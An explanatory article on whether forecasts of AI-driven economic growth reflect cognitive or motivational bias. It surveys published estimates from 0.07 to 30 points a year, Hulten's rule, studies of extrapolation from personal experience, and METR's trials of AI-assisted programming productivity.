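# Cognitive and motivational biases in forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

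## What is being forecast, and what would count as a bias

Economists, banks, public agencies and AI researchers publish forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth. These range from an addition of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to an economy that grows by 30% a year. One psychological explanation for the high forecasts is that forecasters have watched AI change their own jobs and assume it will do the same everywhere, trust neat mathematical models too much, or would like a boom. Sceptics face a similar charge of clinging to the growth rates of the last century. Testing either claim requires being clear about what the forecasts measure and what counts as a bias.

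### Growth and its measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and real GDP is the same figure with price changes removed. Gross world product is the total GDP of all countries. Economic growth normally means growth in real GDP. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects US real GDP to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026).

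Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery hires a second baker, buys a second oven and makes twice as much bread, its TFP does not change. If the original baker and oven make 10% more bread because of a better method, TFP rises by 10%. In rich countries, which already have a lot of capital, growth comes mainly from TFP, as the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) explains. Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, rises with TFP and also when each worker gets more machines.

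Explosive growth means the whole economy growing by roughly 20 to 30% a year, sustained for years, which is about ten times faster than in today's rich countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set the threshold at a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest earlier value. Measuring against the highest earlier value excludes recoveries, so an economy that halves in a war and then grows by 40% in a year does not qualify.

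Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large ones:

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 10 years (today = 1) | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | about 700 |

A government has to plan for one of these rows and may pick the wrong one. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest essay, warns that a state borrowing against an AI windfall risks a debt crisis if the windfall does not come, while a state that plans for ordinary growth may face mass unemployment with a benefits system designed for less severe job losses.

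### The published range

The most convenient collection of forecasts is the economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which lists fourteen published between March 2023 and September 2025. It gives each as "annual excess growth", meaning percentage points added to the yearly growth rate. Nine are at or below 1.3 points, and the lowest is 0.07, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The next three are 1.5 from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, 2.5 from the Bank for International Settlements, and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The remaining two are far higher, at 18 from Korinek and Suh and 30 from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI.

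Official forecasts from 2026 fall in the lower cluster. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) finds estimates from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year and takes 0.6 as the midpoint. In January the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 points for world growth in the medium term, according to a Reuters report carried by AL24 News. CBO's projections include 0.1 of a point, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The growth theorist Charles Jones also expects a modest addition in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very fast, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

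| Forecast | Points a year | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | TFP, United States |
| CBO (2026) | 0.1 | Productivity, United States |
| IMF (2026) | 0.1–0.8 | GDP growth, world |
| World Bank, midpoint | 0.6 | TFP, from mostly US studies |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Labour productivity, United States |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Productivity and output, United States |
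| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Whole growth rate, in one scenario |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | 30 | Whole growth rate of gross world product, in a model |

The right-hand column is a reason to be wary of the middle one. The literature cites three different numbers from one Goldman Sachs report. The 1.5-point figure is for labour productivity. The World Bank cites the report for about 1 point of TFP, which is consistent with the first figure once investment is included. Higher TFP makes machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and output per worker rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP. The third number is for world GDP, which could be 7% higher after ten years, or 0.7 points a year.

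That last figure describes a *level*, which is easy to confuse with a growth rate. A technology that raises GDP by 7% over a decade and then adds nothing more leaves GDP permanently higher but the long-run growth rate unchanged. The Council of Economic Advisers lists level estimates from 1% to 45%, and in the same column includes a model whose 45% is growth *per year*, with a note explaining the difference. AI Frontiers confuses the two when it calls the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek 25-fold. That ratio is 18% divided by 0.71%, but the 18% is one year's growth and the 0.71% is a ten-year gain, so the annual gap is about 250-fold.

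The Council of Economic Advisers also argues that AI investment added to US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and that this seems to rule out the lowest few estimates. This inference is doubtful because those estimates concern lasting gains from using AI, while spending on a data centre counts towards GDP in the year it occurs, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

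The two numbers at the top need the most caution. Both are total growth rates, so a fair comparison with the others would subtract two or three percentage points for growth that would have happened anyway. More importantly, neither is simply what its authors expect. Korinek and Suh's 18% is a conditional forecast, which assumes that all work is automated within twenty years. The 30% is what GATE produces on its default settings. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says that the group built the model for qualitative insight rather than precise prediction, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, has written "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the United States over the next ten years. Diagnosing the psychology behind the 30% would therefore first require finding someone who believes it. Erdil and Besiroglu do give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive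 growth by 2100, but they add that any such prediction stretches economic models beyond the range in which anyone has tested them.

### Bias, noise and honest disagreement

A bias is an error that pushes forecasts in one direction, given the evidence available when the forecasters made them. Noise is random error that scatters forecasts in both directions. Suppose AI turns out to add exactly 1 percentage point to annual growth. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 points are noisy, but their average is right. Forecasts of 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 are equally scattered, but their average is 2 points too high. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the scatter), which gives 0 + 0.32 for the first group and 4 + 0.32 for the second. Averaging forecasts from more people of the same kind reduces the noise but not the bias.

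Bias also has to be judged against the evidence available when the forecast was made. Covid did not show that someone who in 2018 put a 2% chance on a pandemic in 2020 was biased. We likewise see only one outcome for the economy, and a sound forecast can still turn out wrong.

Plenty of the disagreement between forecasts comes from assumptions on which sensible people differ, so it need not be a sign of bias. The World Bank attributes much of the spread to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with, how much it helps, how fast firms adopt it, and whether the gain happens once or continues. AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to different views on whether AI will master tasks with no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will slow its use, and whether it can automate research.

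*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same multiplication as Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% over ten years but arrives at about 20%. Two inputs account for the whole 28-fold gap. The paper puts the average gain on an AI-assisted task at 175%, because it projects that models will keep improving, while Acemoglu used 27%. It also counts every task exposed to AI, while Acemoglu counted only the 23% of them that he expected firms to automate at a profit within the decade. Critics can dispute any of these choices on the merits, but to call one biased they would also have to show that a habit of thought or a wish moved the number away from where the evidence alone would have put it.

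Strategic forecasting is different because the forecaster publishes a forecast they don't believe in order to benefit from it. A chief executive who privately expects 3% growth but tells investors to expect 10% is misleading them, though the private forecast may be sound. Erdil's remark about GATE is not an example, since he publicly disowned the number. Strategic exaggeration should shrink when people answer anonymously or have to bet, whereas people with a sincere bias will still bet on their forecast.

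Psychologists distinguish cognitive biases from motivational ones, though both produce sincere errors. A cognitive bias is a fault in handling evidence that would remain even if the forecaster had nothing at stake. For example, a programmer makes a cognitive error if she finds that AI has doubled the speed of her work and treats her work as a fair sample of all work. She would make the same error if she dreaded the result. In a motivational bias, the forecaster's wishes affect how she handles evidence. She accepts welcome evidence quickly and checks unwelcome evidence closely, without intending to deceive anyone. To tell the two biases apart, one would hold the evidence fixed and change the stakes. If the programmer's forecast changed when she sold her AI shares, her error was motivational, whereas if it changed only when she saw data on nurses and electricians, it was cognitive. In practice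 the two are hard to separate, because a person's wishes can also affect which samples she looks for.

### Judging forecasts before the outcome

The usual way to find a bias is to compare many forecasts with what happened and see whether the errors lean one way. Nobody can do this yet for AI and growth, because most of the forecasts concern the 2030s or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts also have no track record in predicting AI that matches human abilities in general, so nobody can check how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The paper also reports that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2022 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and that the date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT came out. The medians alone don't show whether this thirteen-year shift was sensible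 learning or a change of mood.

Waiting will only partly show which forecasts were right. CBO sees about a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range more than thirty times as wide as the 0.1 percentage point it expects AI to add. Economists may therefore still disagree in 2036 about whether AI added 0.1 or 0.6 points. Explosive growth would be obvious if it happened, but its absence would not refute a forecast whose conditions were not met. Korinek and Suh's 18% forecast, for example, assumes that machines automate all work, so it will not have been wrong if they have not done so by then.

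So researchers compare groups instead, and here the evidence needs careful reading. AI workers might forecast more growth than economists for at least three reasons, and a gap between two averages fits all of them. (The gap may also be small: Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found group differences minor beside the disagreement within each group.)

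Bias is one possible reason that AI workers' forecasts differ from other people's. If bias explains the gap, forecasts should vary with things that have no bearing on the economy, such as the wording of the question or the forecaster's shareholding. The gap should also persist after both groups have studied the same evidence. On short-term questions, AI workers should tend to overestimate change, and to do so more than other people.

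Alternatively, AI workers may know more, since they see unreleased systems and can judge how fast the next ones will come. In that case, economists given the same information should move their forecasts towards those of AI workers, and the AI workers' short-range forecasts should prove more accurate. But this advantage should vary by question. People at an AI laboratory learn a good deal about next year's models but much less about how long a hospital takes to change its routines, which economists who study the spread of technology probably understand better. An insider who forecasts new models well but their adoption badly has good information and is applying it too broadly.

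The remaining possible explanation is a selection effect, in which people who already expected AI to transform the economy went to work on it. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for forecasts before and after they join. If new recruits already held the high forecast when they applied, the job did not produce it. Researchers would also have to follow those who leave, since an industry that loses its doubters grows more confident without anyone changing their mind. A selection effect would not show who is right, because some of those recruits may have joined early after reading the evidence well.

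Surveys also add a selection effect. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. They could reweight the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited. The AI groups were too small for this, so their answers may not represent AI workers in general.

### What a suspect origin does and does not show

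A biased forecast can still be true. Suppose the tests show that a forecaster expects explosive growth because he owns shares in an AI company. It does not follow that growth will be slow, because his shares have no effect on whether the forecast is true. Philosophers call this mistaken inference the genetic fallacy.

The origins of a forecast matter when the forecaster's word is the evidence. The weight of his word depends on how much more likely he would be to predict explosive growth if it were coming than if it were not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking explosive growth is 10% likely. A careful expert who would predict it 80% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't should raise that estimate to about 31%. A shareholder who would predict it 90% of the time either way should leave it at 10%. Discovering the shareholder's bias removes the support his forecast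 seemed to give, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10%.

Most forecasters fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a forecaster would predict an explosion 95% of the time if one were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. His prediction of an explosion should still raise the listener's probability slightly, to about 15%. If he instead forecasts ordinary growth, against his interest, that probability should drop to between 1 and 2%. Forecasts that go against a known lean are therefore unusually informative, while those that follow it can be nearly worthless. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who has built a reputation on doubting technology booms.

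Readers depend less on a forecaster's word when the forecast comes with a published argument. Erdil and Besiroglu publish their equations and parameter values, so anyone can rework them. Their funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has no bearing on whether the algebra is correct. Open Philanthropy also funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median respondent in every group expects growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030. The source of a forecast still matters somewhat, because a growth model involves many choices and readers see only the ones its author kept. Someone who wanted a large number, or a small one, could try twenty settings and publish only the result they liked best. Rerunning the model with the other nineteen would catch this without anyone having to guess at the author's motives.

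## Generalising from one's own job to the whole economy

A programmer who sees AI take over much of her work, and on that basis forecasts an economic boom, is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. AI has transformed my tasks.
2. My tasks are a fair sample of the tasks other people do.
3. So AI will transform most tasks, and the whole economy will speed up about as much as I have.

The opening claim may be wrong even for programmers, whose measured speed-ups are in dispute. Even if it is right, the argument depends on whether her tasks are typical, and in some ways they aren't. She works entirely on a computer and can run a piece of code to see within seconds whether it works. A roofer can do neither, and a judge works mostly with text but has no such test for whether a judgment is correct.

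Estimates of how much work AI can affect also suggest that programming is unusual. In one of the forecasts Cunningham collected, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that generative AI could substantially affect about 40% of US GDP. Occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings are the most exposed. These figures depend on what AI could do when researchers listed the tasks, so they may now be too low, but a later list would still show large differences between jobs.

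A programmer may know that her job is unusual but still adjust her forecast too little for it. This error is more plausible than believing that everyone's work is like one's own, a claim few people would defend.

### Personal experience and national forecasts

Economists have measured this kind of error in other forecasts. In *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes*, Kuchler and Zafar (2019) used responses from 8,104 Americans to a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey between December 2012 and April 2017. Each respondent took part for up to a year. In one question, respondents forecast how much average US house prices would change over the next year. Everyone was forecasting the same number, so anyone who knew the national figures and used them properly would have given the same answer wherever they lived.

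Respondents in Kuchler and Zafar's study tended to expect faster growth in US house prices if local prices had risen faster. Each extra percentage point of growth in their postal district over the previous year raised their national forecast by about 0.1 points. The effect was about 0.2 points when the study used statewide prices instead. These effects are modest. The average national forecast was 5.5%, and people in a district where prices had grown 5.4 points faster than elsewhere (one standard deviation) gave forecasts about half a point higher.

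The survey also asked how likely US unemployment was to be higher a year later. The average answer was about 37%, and unemployed people's answers were 6.7 percentage points higher than employed people's. But when Kuchler and Zafar compared each person's answers in and out of work, the difference shrank to 1.4 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the two groups, and only a small part from the experience of being unemployed. Even that part seems to come from people who became more optimistic after finding work, since those who lost a job did not detectably change their forecasts. The sample contained only 271 job losses and 323 moves into work, so this contrast between job losers and job finders is uncertain. A survey that only compared AI workers with everyone else could similarly exaggerate the effect of their jobs on their forecasts.

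Relying on personal experience can be sensible for someone who has little else to go on. If that is why people do it, they should rely on it more where it is more informative. Kuchler and Zafar found no sign of this. Local house prices influenced forecasts of national prices about as much in districts where prices usually move with the national market as in districts where they don't. They also influenced forecasts for the year after next about as much as nearer-term forecasts, even though local prices hardly help to predict national prices that far ahead.

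Homeowners and renters extrapolated to the same degree. This helps distinguish cognitive from motivational bias, because rising house prices benefit owners and hurt renters. If wishful thinking explained the results, the two groups should have differed.

It is unclear how strongly this applies to AI researchers. People with degrees and good numeracy extrapolated less, and AI researchers usually have both. But their experience is much more extreme than a local housing boom. If a programmer's output grew by 50% in a year and she extrapolated at the rates found for house prices, she would add 5 to 10 percentage points to her forecast of national growth. That is far outside the range in which the relationship has been observed, so the calculation shows only that a weak tendency could matter when the experience is extreme. The AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues had much the same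 median forecast to 2030 as everyone else, which is some evidence against such an effect.

Business executives also generalise from what they see, though they might be expected to know more about the economy than the average household. In *No Firm Is an Island?*, Andrade, Coibion and colleagues (2020) used a French survey that has asked manufacturers about their plans and the wider economy every quarter since 1992. About 2,500 firms reply each time, and top executives are meant to fill in the form. The researchers accounted for national inflation to isolate price changes specific to one of about 150 industries. After such a price rise in its own industry, a firm became more likely to predict higher prices across France, and the effect lasted.

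A price rise in one industry can spread to its customers, so the executives may have been right to generalise from their own industry. To test this, Andrade and colleagues dropped the industries whose prices helped to predict later national inflation, and the result barely changed. In a placebo test, prices from an unrelated industry had no effect on the firm's expectations. The survey only asked whether national prices would rise, fall or stay the same, so the executives' errors can't be measured in percentage points.

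Andrade and colleagues interpret this more charitably than Kuchler and Zafar interpret their own results. An executive who sees prices rising around her can't immediately tell whether the cause is local or national, so it is reasonable for her to give some weight to both. AI workers may be in a similar position, because they have seen a large change in one industry and have to guess whether it is specific to software or will reach other industries later.

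### What one sector adds to the total

There is a simple way to check how far a gain in one sector can move the whole economy. Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, gives an approximate rule:

gain in total productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × proportional cost saving

Suppose AI halves costs in a sector that accounts for 4% of output. Multiplying the sector's share by the saving gives a gain of 2% for the whole economy (0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02). The sector used 4% of the country's workers and machines and can now produce the same amount with 2%, which frees the other 2% to make something else. If costs take ten years to halve, this adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for a decade and then stops. A forecaster who applied the 50% saving to the whole economy would overestimate the gain by a factor of 25.

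The rule is accurate for small changes but unreliable for large ones, because it assumes the sector's share of the economy stays the same. Suppose costs in the 4% sector keep halving while people buy no more of its product than before. The first halving frees 2% of the economy's resources, the second 1% and the third 0.5%. Even if the product became free, the total could not exceed 4%, and the tasks that had not become cheaper would limit output (economists call these tasks weak links). If people instead keep spending 4% of their income on the product, they get twice as much of it after each halving, and each halving adds about 2.8%. The gain is larger if spending shifts towards the product as it gets cheaper.

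The rule can also underestimate the gain when AI affects many sectors at once. If costs halved everywhere, the same workers and machines could make twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the rule gives only 50%.

### How Acemoglu reaches 0.07 points a year

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies Hulten's rule to the United States. The calculation in his 2024 draft goes as follows:

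- AI could do or assist with about 20% of the tasks in the economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and 0.20 × 0.23 gives 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks. Labour is only part of what a task costs (about 57%, judging by his final figure), so the total saving is about 15%.
- Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.71%, which is about 0.07% a year when spread over ten years.

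He then argues that even this is too high, because the experiments behind the 27% studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have easily measured success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year total to less than 0.55%. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) calls a gain of 0.71 points *a year* plausible.

Other economists have since used the same approach and got much higher numbers. Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his result. Penn Wharton's estimate is 0.15. A 2025 study for the OECD combines gains on individual tasks with each sector's exposure to AI and expected adoption. Its highest estimate for labour productivity is 1.3 points a year. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) calculates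 that this would add $416 billion to the US economy after one year.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek do a similar calculation. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, which gives an overall gain of 18%. So Hulten's rule does not always give a low forecast, but it requires the forecaster to state what share of the economy the gain applies to. Someone who generalises from her own job in effect sets that share at 100%.

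The more serious objection to Acemoglu is that Hulten's rule adds up savings on work people already do, so it misses new products and faster discovery. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but excludes the most important ones, including its effect on research. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if machine learning let more fields of science make progress by spending on computing. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek account for faster innovation by adding a percentage point a year on top of their one-off gain of 18%. That point matters more in the long run because it continues after the one-off gain has ended.

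### Research as the source of growth

Research is also what the heads of AI companies know best, and some economists and forecasters think they overrate it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) gives three examples. Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them were kinds of research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread through the whole economy, but he also wrote that its effect on science may "surpass everything else".

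Erdil and Barnett reply that research accounted for about 20% of US labour productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year over that period, of which total factor productivity (TFP) contributed about 0.8 points. Official statistics attribute 0.2 points to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, which is a smaller part of spending but has wider benefits, bringing the total to 0.4. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

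They also estimate that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They therefore think a company with a machine that could do any job would earn more by using it for ordinary work than for research.

They also argue that research will be harder to automate with AI than people expect. Of the 14 tasks that an official US survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only 6, such as writing articles and grant applications, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Just one of the five most important tasks was in this group. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

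The task count is weaker evidence than the growth figures. Erdil and Barnett call their labels guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they marked "plan and direct studies" as needing more than abstract reasoning, though much of the planning happens at a desk. The count also doesn't show how much of a scientist's time each task takes. And medical science involves more laboratory work than AI research does, so the example doesn't show how much of AI research, the case that matters most to AI companies, needs more than abstract reasoning.

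There are good reasons to think that AI research could be automated early even if medical research is not. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them would save a lot of money, and few regulations restrict it. Their employers understand the work and have detailed records of it to train AI on. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones. If AI then improved AI, the gains might reach other jobs sooner than we would expect from the historical figures.

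Epoch AI thinks better software alone could keep improving itself only if researchers didn't also need more computing power for experiments, and it expects they would need it. But it admits that nobody has a good estimate of how far ideas can replace experiments.

The 20% figure measures how much research contributed when people did it and the number of researchers grew slowly. A hundredfold increase in research effort could contribute far more. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, which is already more than most of the published forecasts. They disagree with the AI leaders about whether automating everything else would add even more.

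Correcting the alleged error of generalising from one's own job need not lead to a lower forecast. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation eventually to speed up growth perhaps tenfold or more, mostly by automating ordinary jobs, but they disagree about when. In a recorded conversation, they estimated when US or world growth might exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil also said he had underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and he considers revenue growth better evidence about the economy than progress in mathematics.

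Neither of them says that AI leaders overrate research *because* they are researchers. That could explain the leaders' emphasis, but so could other things. For example, curing a disease is worth more to people than it adds to GDP, so someone describing the benefits of AI might well start with cures without having any view on where growth comes from.

In the conversation, Barnett comes closest to saying that people generalise from their own jobs. He says that people are biased towards thinking that the most important tasks for AI are those few humans can do, such as advanced mathematics, when most of the economy's value comes from things almost everyone can do. Erdil adds that these common abilities may be especially hard for machines because evolution has had a long time to refine them in humans. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find hard what people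 find easy. But the bias Barnett describes is about admiring rare skills, so a plumber could overrate mathematicians without generalising from his own work.

No known published work explicitly accuses AI forecasters of generalising from their own jobs, or tests whether they do so when forecasting AI-driven growth. A good test would follow the design of Kuchler and Zafar and ask the same workers for growth forecasts before and after AI changes their jobs. If forecasts rose only among workers whose jobs had changed, and rose just as much among those whose jobs are poor guides to the rest of the economy, this would be fairly strong evidence of the bias.

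### Software as a leading indicator

People who work in AI can argue that software is simply the first industry to change and that others will follow, which is a better argument than claiming that their own jobs are typical. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) supports this by pointing out that the best coding models are trained on very general data and are often good at other things. According to the piece, there is no reason for the effects to stay within software. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey describes AI in software engineering as becoming roughly a "digital worker". He thinks the last few years contain important new information that a forecast based on older growth data would miss.

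This argument is reasonable because it depends on the order in which work will change, not on what work is like now. An early case can be informative without being typical, just as countries can learn from a neighbour that is hit first by an epidemic. Models are also trained on general data, which is evidence that their abilities will carry over to other jobs.

Gains in coding are weaker evidence that gains elsewhere will be as large or arrive as quickly. A coding model can learn from millions of attempts because a computer can check each one. For a model that advises on hospital management or product design, evidence of whether the advice was good may take months to arrive and may come only from real use. Windows on Theory also accepts that even if robots improve as fast as language models, building enough of them could remain a bottleneck.

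Suppose, though, that the argument is right for a large part of the economy. If AI halved costs over ten years in all of the 40% of US GDP that Penn Wharton considers exposed, Hulten's rule would give a gain of 20%, or about 1.8 percentage points a year. If people kept spending the same shares of their income on each kind of product, the gain would be about 32%, or 2.8 points a year. That would be an extraordinary decade for a rich country, but only about a tenth of explosive growth. Reaching 20 or 30% a year would require something else, such as AI that also does most physical work or greatly speeds up research, and seeing one's own job transformed is little evidence for either.

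### People whose jobs AI does badly

An electrician can make the same mistake in reverse. If he concludes that AI won't do much for the economy because it has only written the occasional email for him, he is also treating his job as a fair sample of all jobs.

Suppose AI halves costs in a fifth of the economy and changes nothing in the rest, so that the total saving is about 10%. A programmer in the affected fifth who generalises from her own job expects a saving of 50%, and an electrician outside it expects none. There are four people like him for every one like her, so their average forecast is also about 10%. Generalising from one's own job biases a group's average forecast only when its members have had similar experiences. For this reason, the average forecast in a survey of AI laboratory staff would be too high, and in a survey of building workers it would be too low.

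People who publish growth forecasts are a mixed group too. Economists who mostly write and analyse data have jobs that AI can help with a lot, so their own experience wouldn't obviously make them sceptical. That would depend on what they had tried and when. Kuchler and Zafar found that house prices over about the previous three years had most of the influence on forecasts, and earlier years had very little. Someone who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and never went back has no newer experience to replace the old.

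AI researchers also use this kind of evidence. In his conversation with Erdil, Barnett described trying to get Operator, an OpenAI program that uses a web browser, to do routine tasks for him. It kept getting stuck on pages that any person could have got past. He used this to illustrate how far AI lagged behind in ordinary work, and it may have been a good example. But it was one person's experience with one early product, so it was no more reliable a guide to what AI can do for the economy than a programmer's good week with AI.

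## Mistaking a personal speed-up for higher output

A programmer who generalises from her own job may also be wrong about that job. She may overestimate how much time AI saves her, and even if she doesn't, she may not use the saved time to finish much more software. Researchers have studied both problems in software development, where the work leaves detailed records.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

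Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude model.

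Before learning which tasks they could use AI on, the developers forecast that it would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they believed they needed 48 minutes with it but needed about 71.

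Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39% and the machine learning experts by 38%. Both groups were less accurate than the developers. The two groups' errors were nearly identical, which is evidence against the idea that working in AI makes people overrate it, at least on this question.

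The experts' error may not have been a bias, since earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% to 56% on simpler tasks. The developers' estimate after the study is harder to excuse, because they had just done the work. But none had done the same task both with and without AI, so they still had to guess how long each task would have taken the other way. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they were wrong about how much AI helped.

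Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. These findings don't explain why the developers *felt* faster, and Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully answer that question. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, and they may have mistaken that for working faster.

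The result comes from 16 people working with early-2025 tools on mature projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### Why the follow-up settles less

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. This time the 10 returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

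METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by itself) was running.

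The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

Developers in 2026 may be right that AI makes them faster and still overestimate by how much. In early 2025, METR found a large gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect. Nobody has repeated that comparison with current tools. METR's result is good evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error now.

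### From saved time to finished work

Suppose a programmer knows exactly how much time AI saves her. She works 40 hours a week, spending 12 (30%) on writing code and 28 on planning, meetings and checking colleagues' work. If AI doubles her coding speed, the same work takes 6 + 28 = 34 hours, so she can do 40 ÷ 34 = 1.18 times as much in a week. If AI wrote the code instantly, the other tasks would still take 28 hours, so she could do at most 40 ÷ 28 = 1.43 times as much. If AI doubles her coding speed but she needs three extra hours to check its code, the same work takes 37 hours and she can do only 40 ÷ 37 = 1.08 times as much.

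These figures assume that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Extra code may be useful without that, in which case her output rises more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is 0 when two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, and it gets larger the more easily one can replace the other. If AI multiplies her speed by β on tasks that took a share s of her time, and she divides her time as well as possible afterwards, her output is multiplied by:

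((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

When ε is exactly 1, this becomes β^s. For the programmer, with s = 0.3, the results are:

| Speed of writing code | Output if ε = 0 | Output if ε = 0.25 | Output if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 1.46 | 2.0 |
| Instant | 1.43 | 1.61 | No limit |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it. The estimate is for the stages of software production, so applying it to one person's week is only an illustration. At that value, speeding up coding tenfold instead of twofold makes little difference to total output, because the rest of the job limits it.

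People often estimate their own speed-up by asking how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, which adds another error. In the last column, the programmer still spends 12 hours a week on code and, with a tenfold speed-up, writes ten times as much. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 + 28 = 148 hours instead of 40, so she reports being 3.7 times as productive, although the value of her work has only doubled. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) explains that this method usually overstates the gain, since it counts tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart that would once have taken a week, but the chart may not be worth a week's work.

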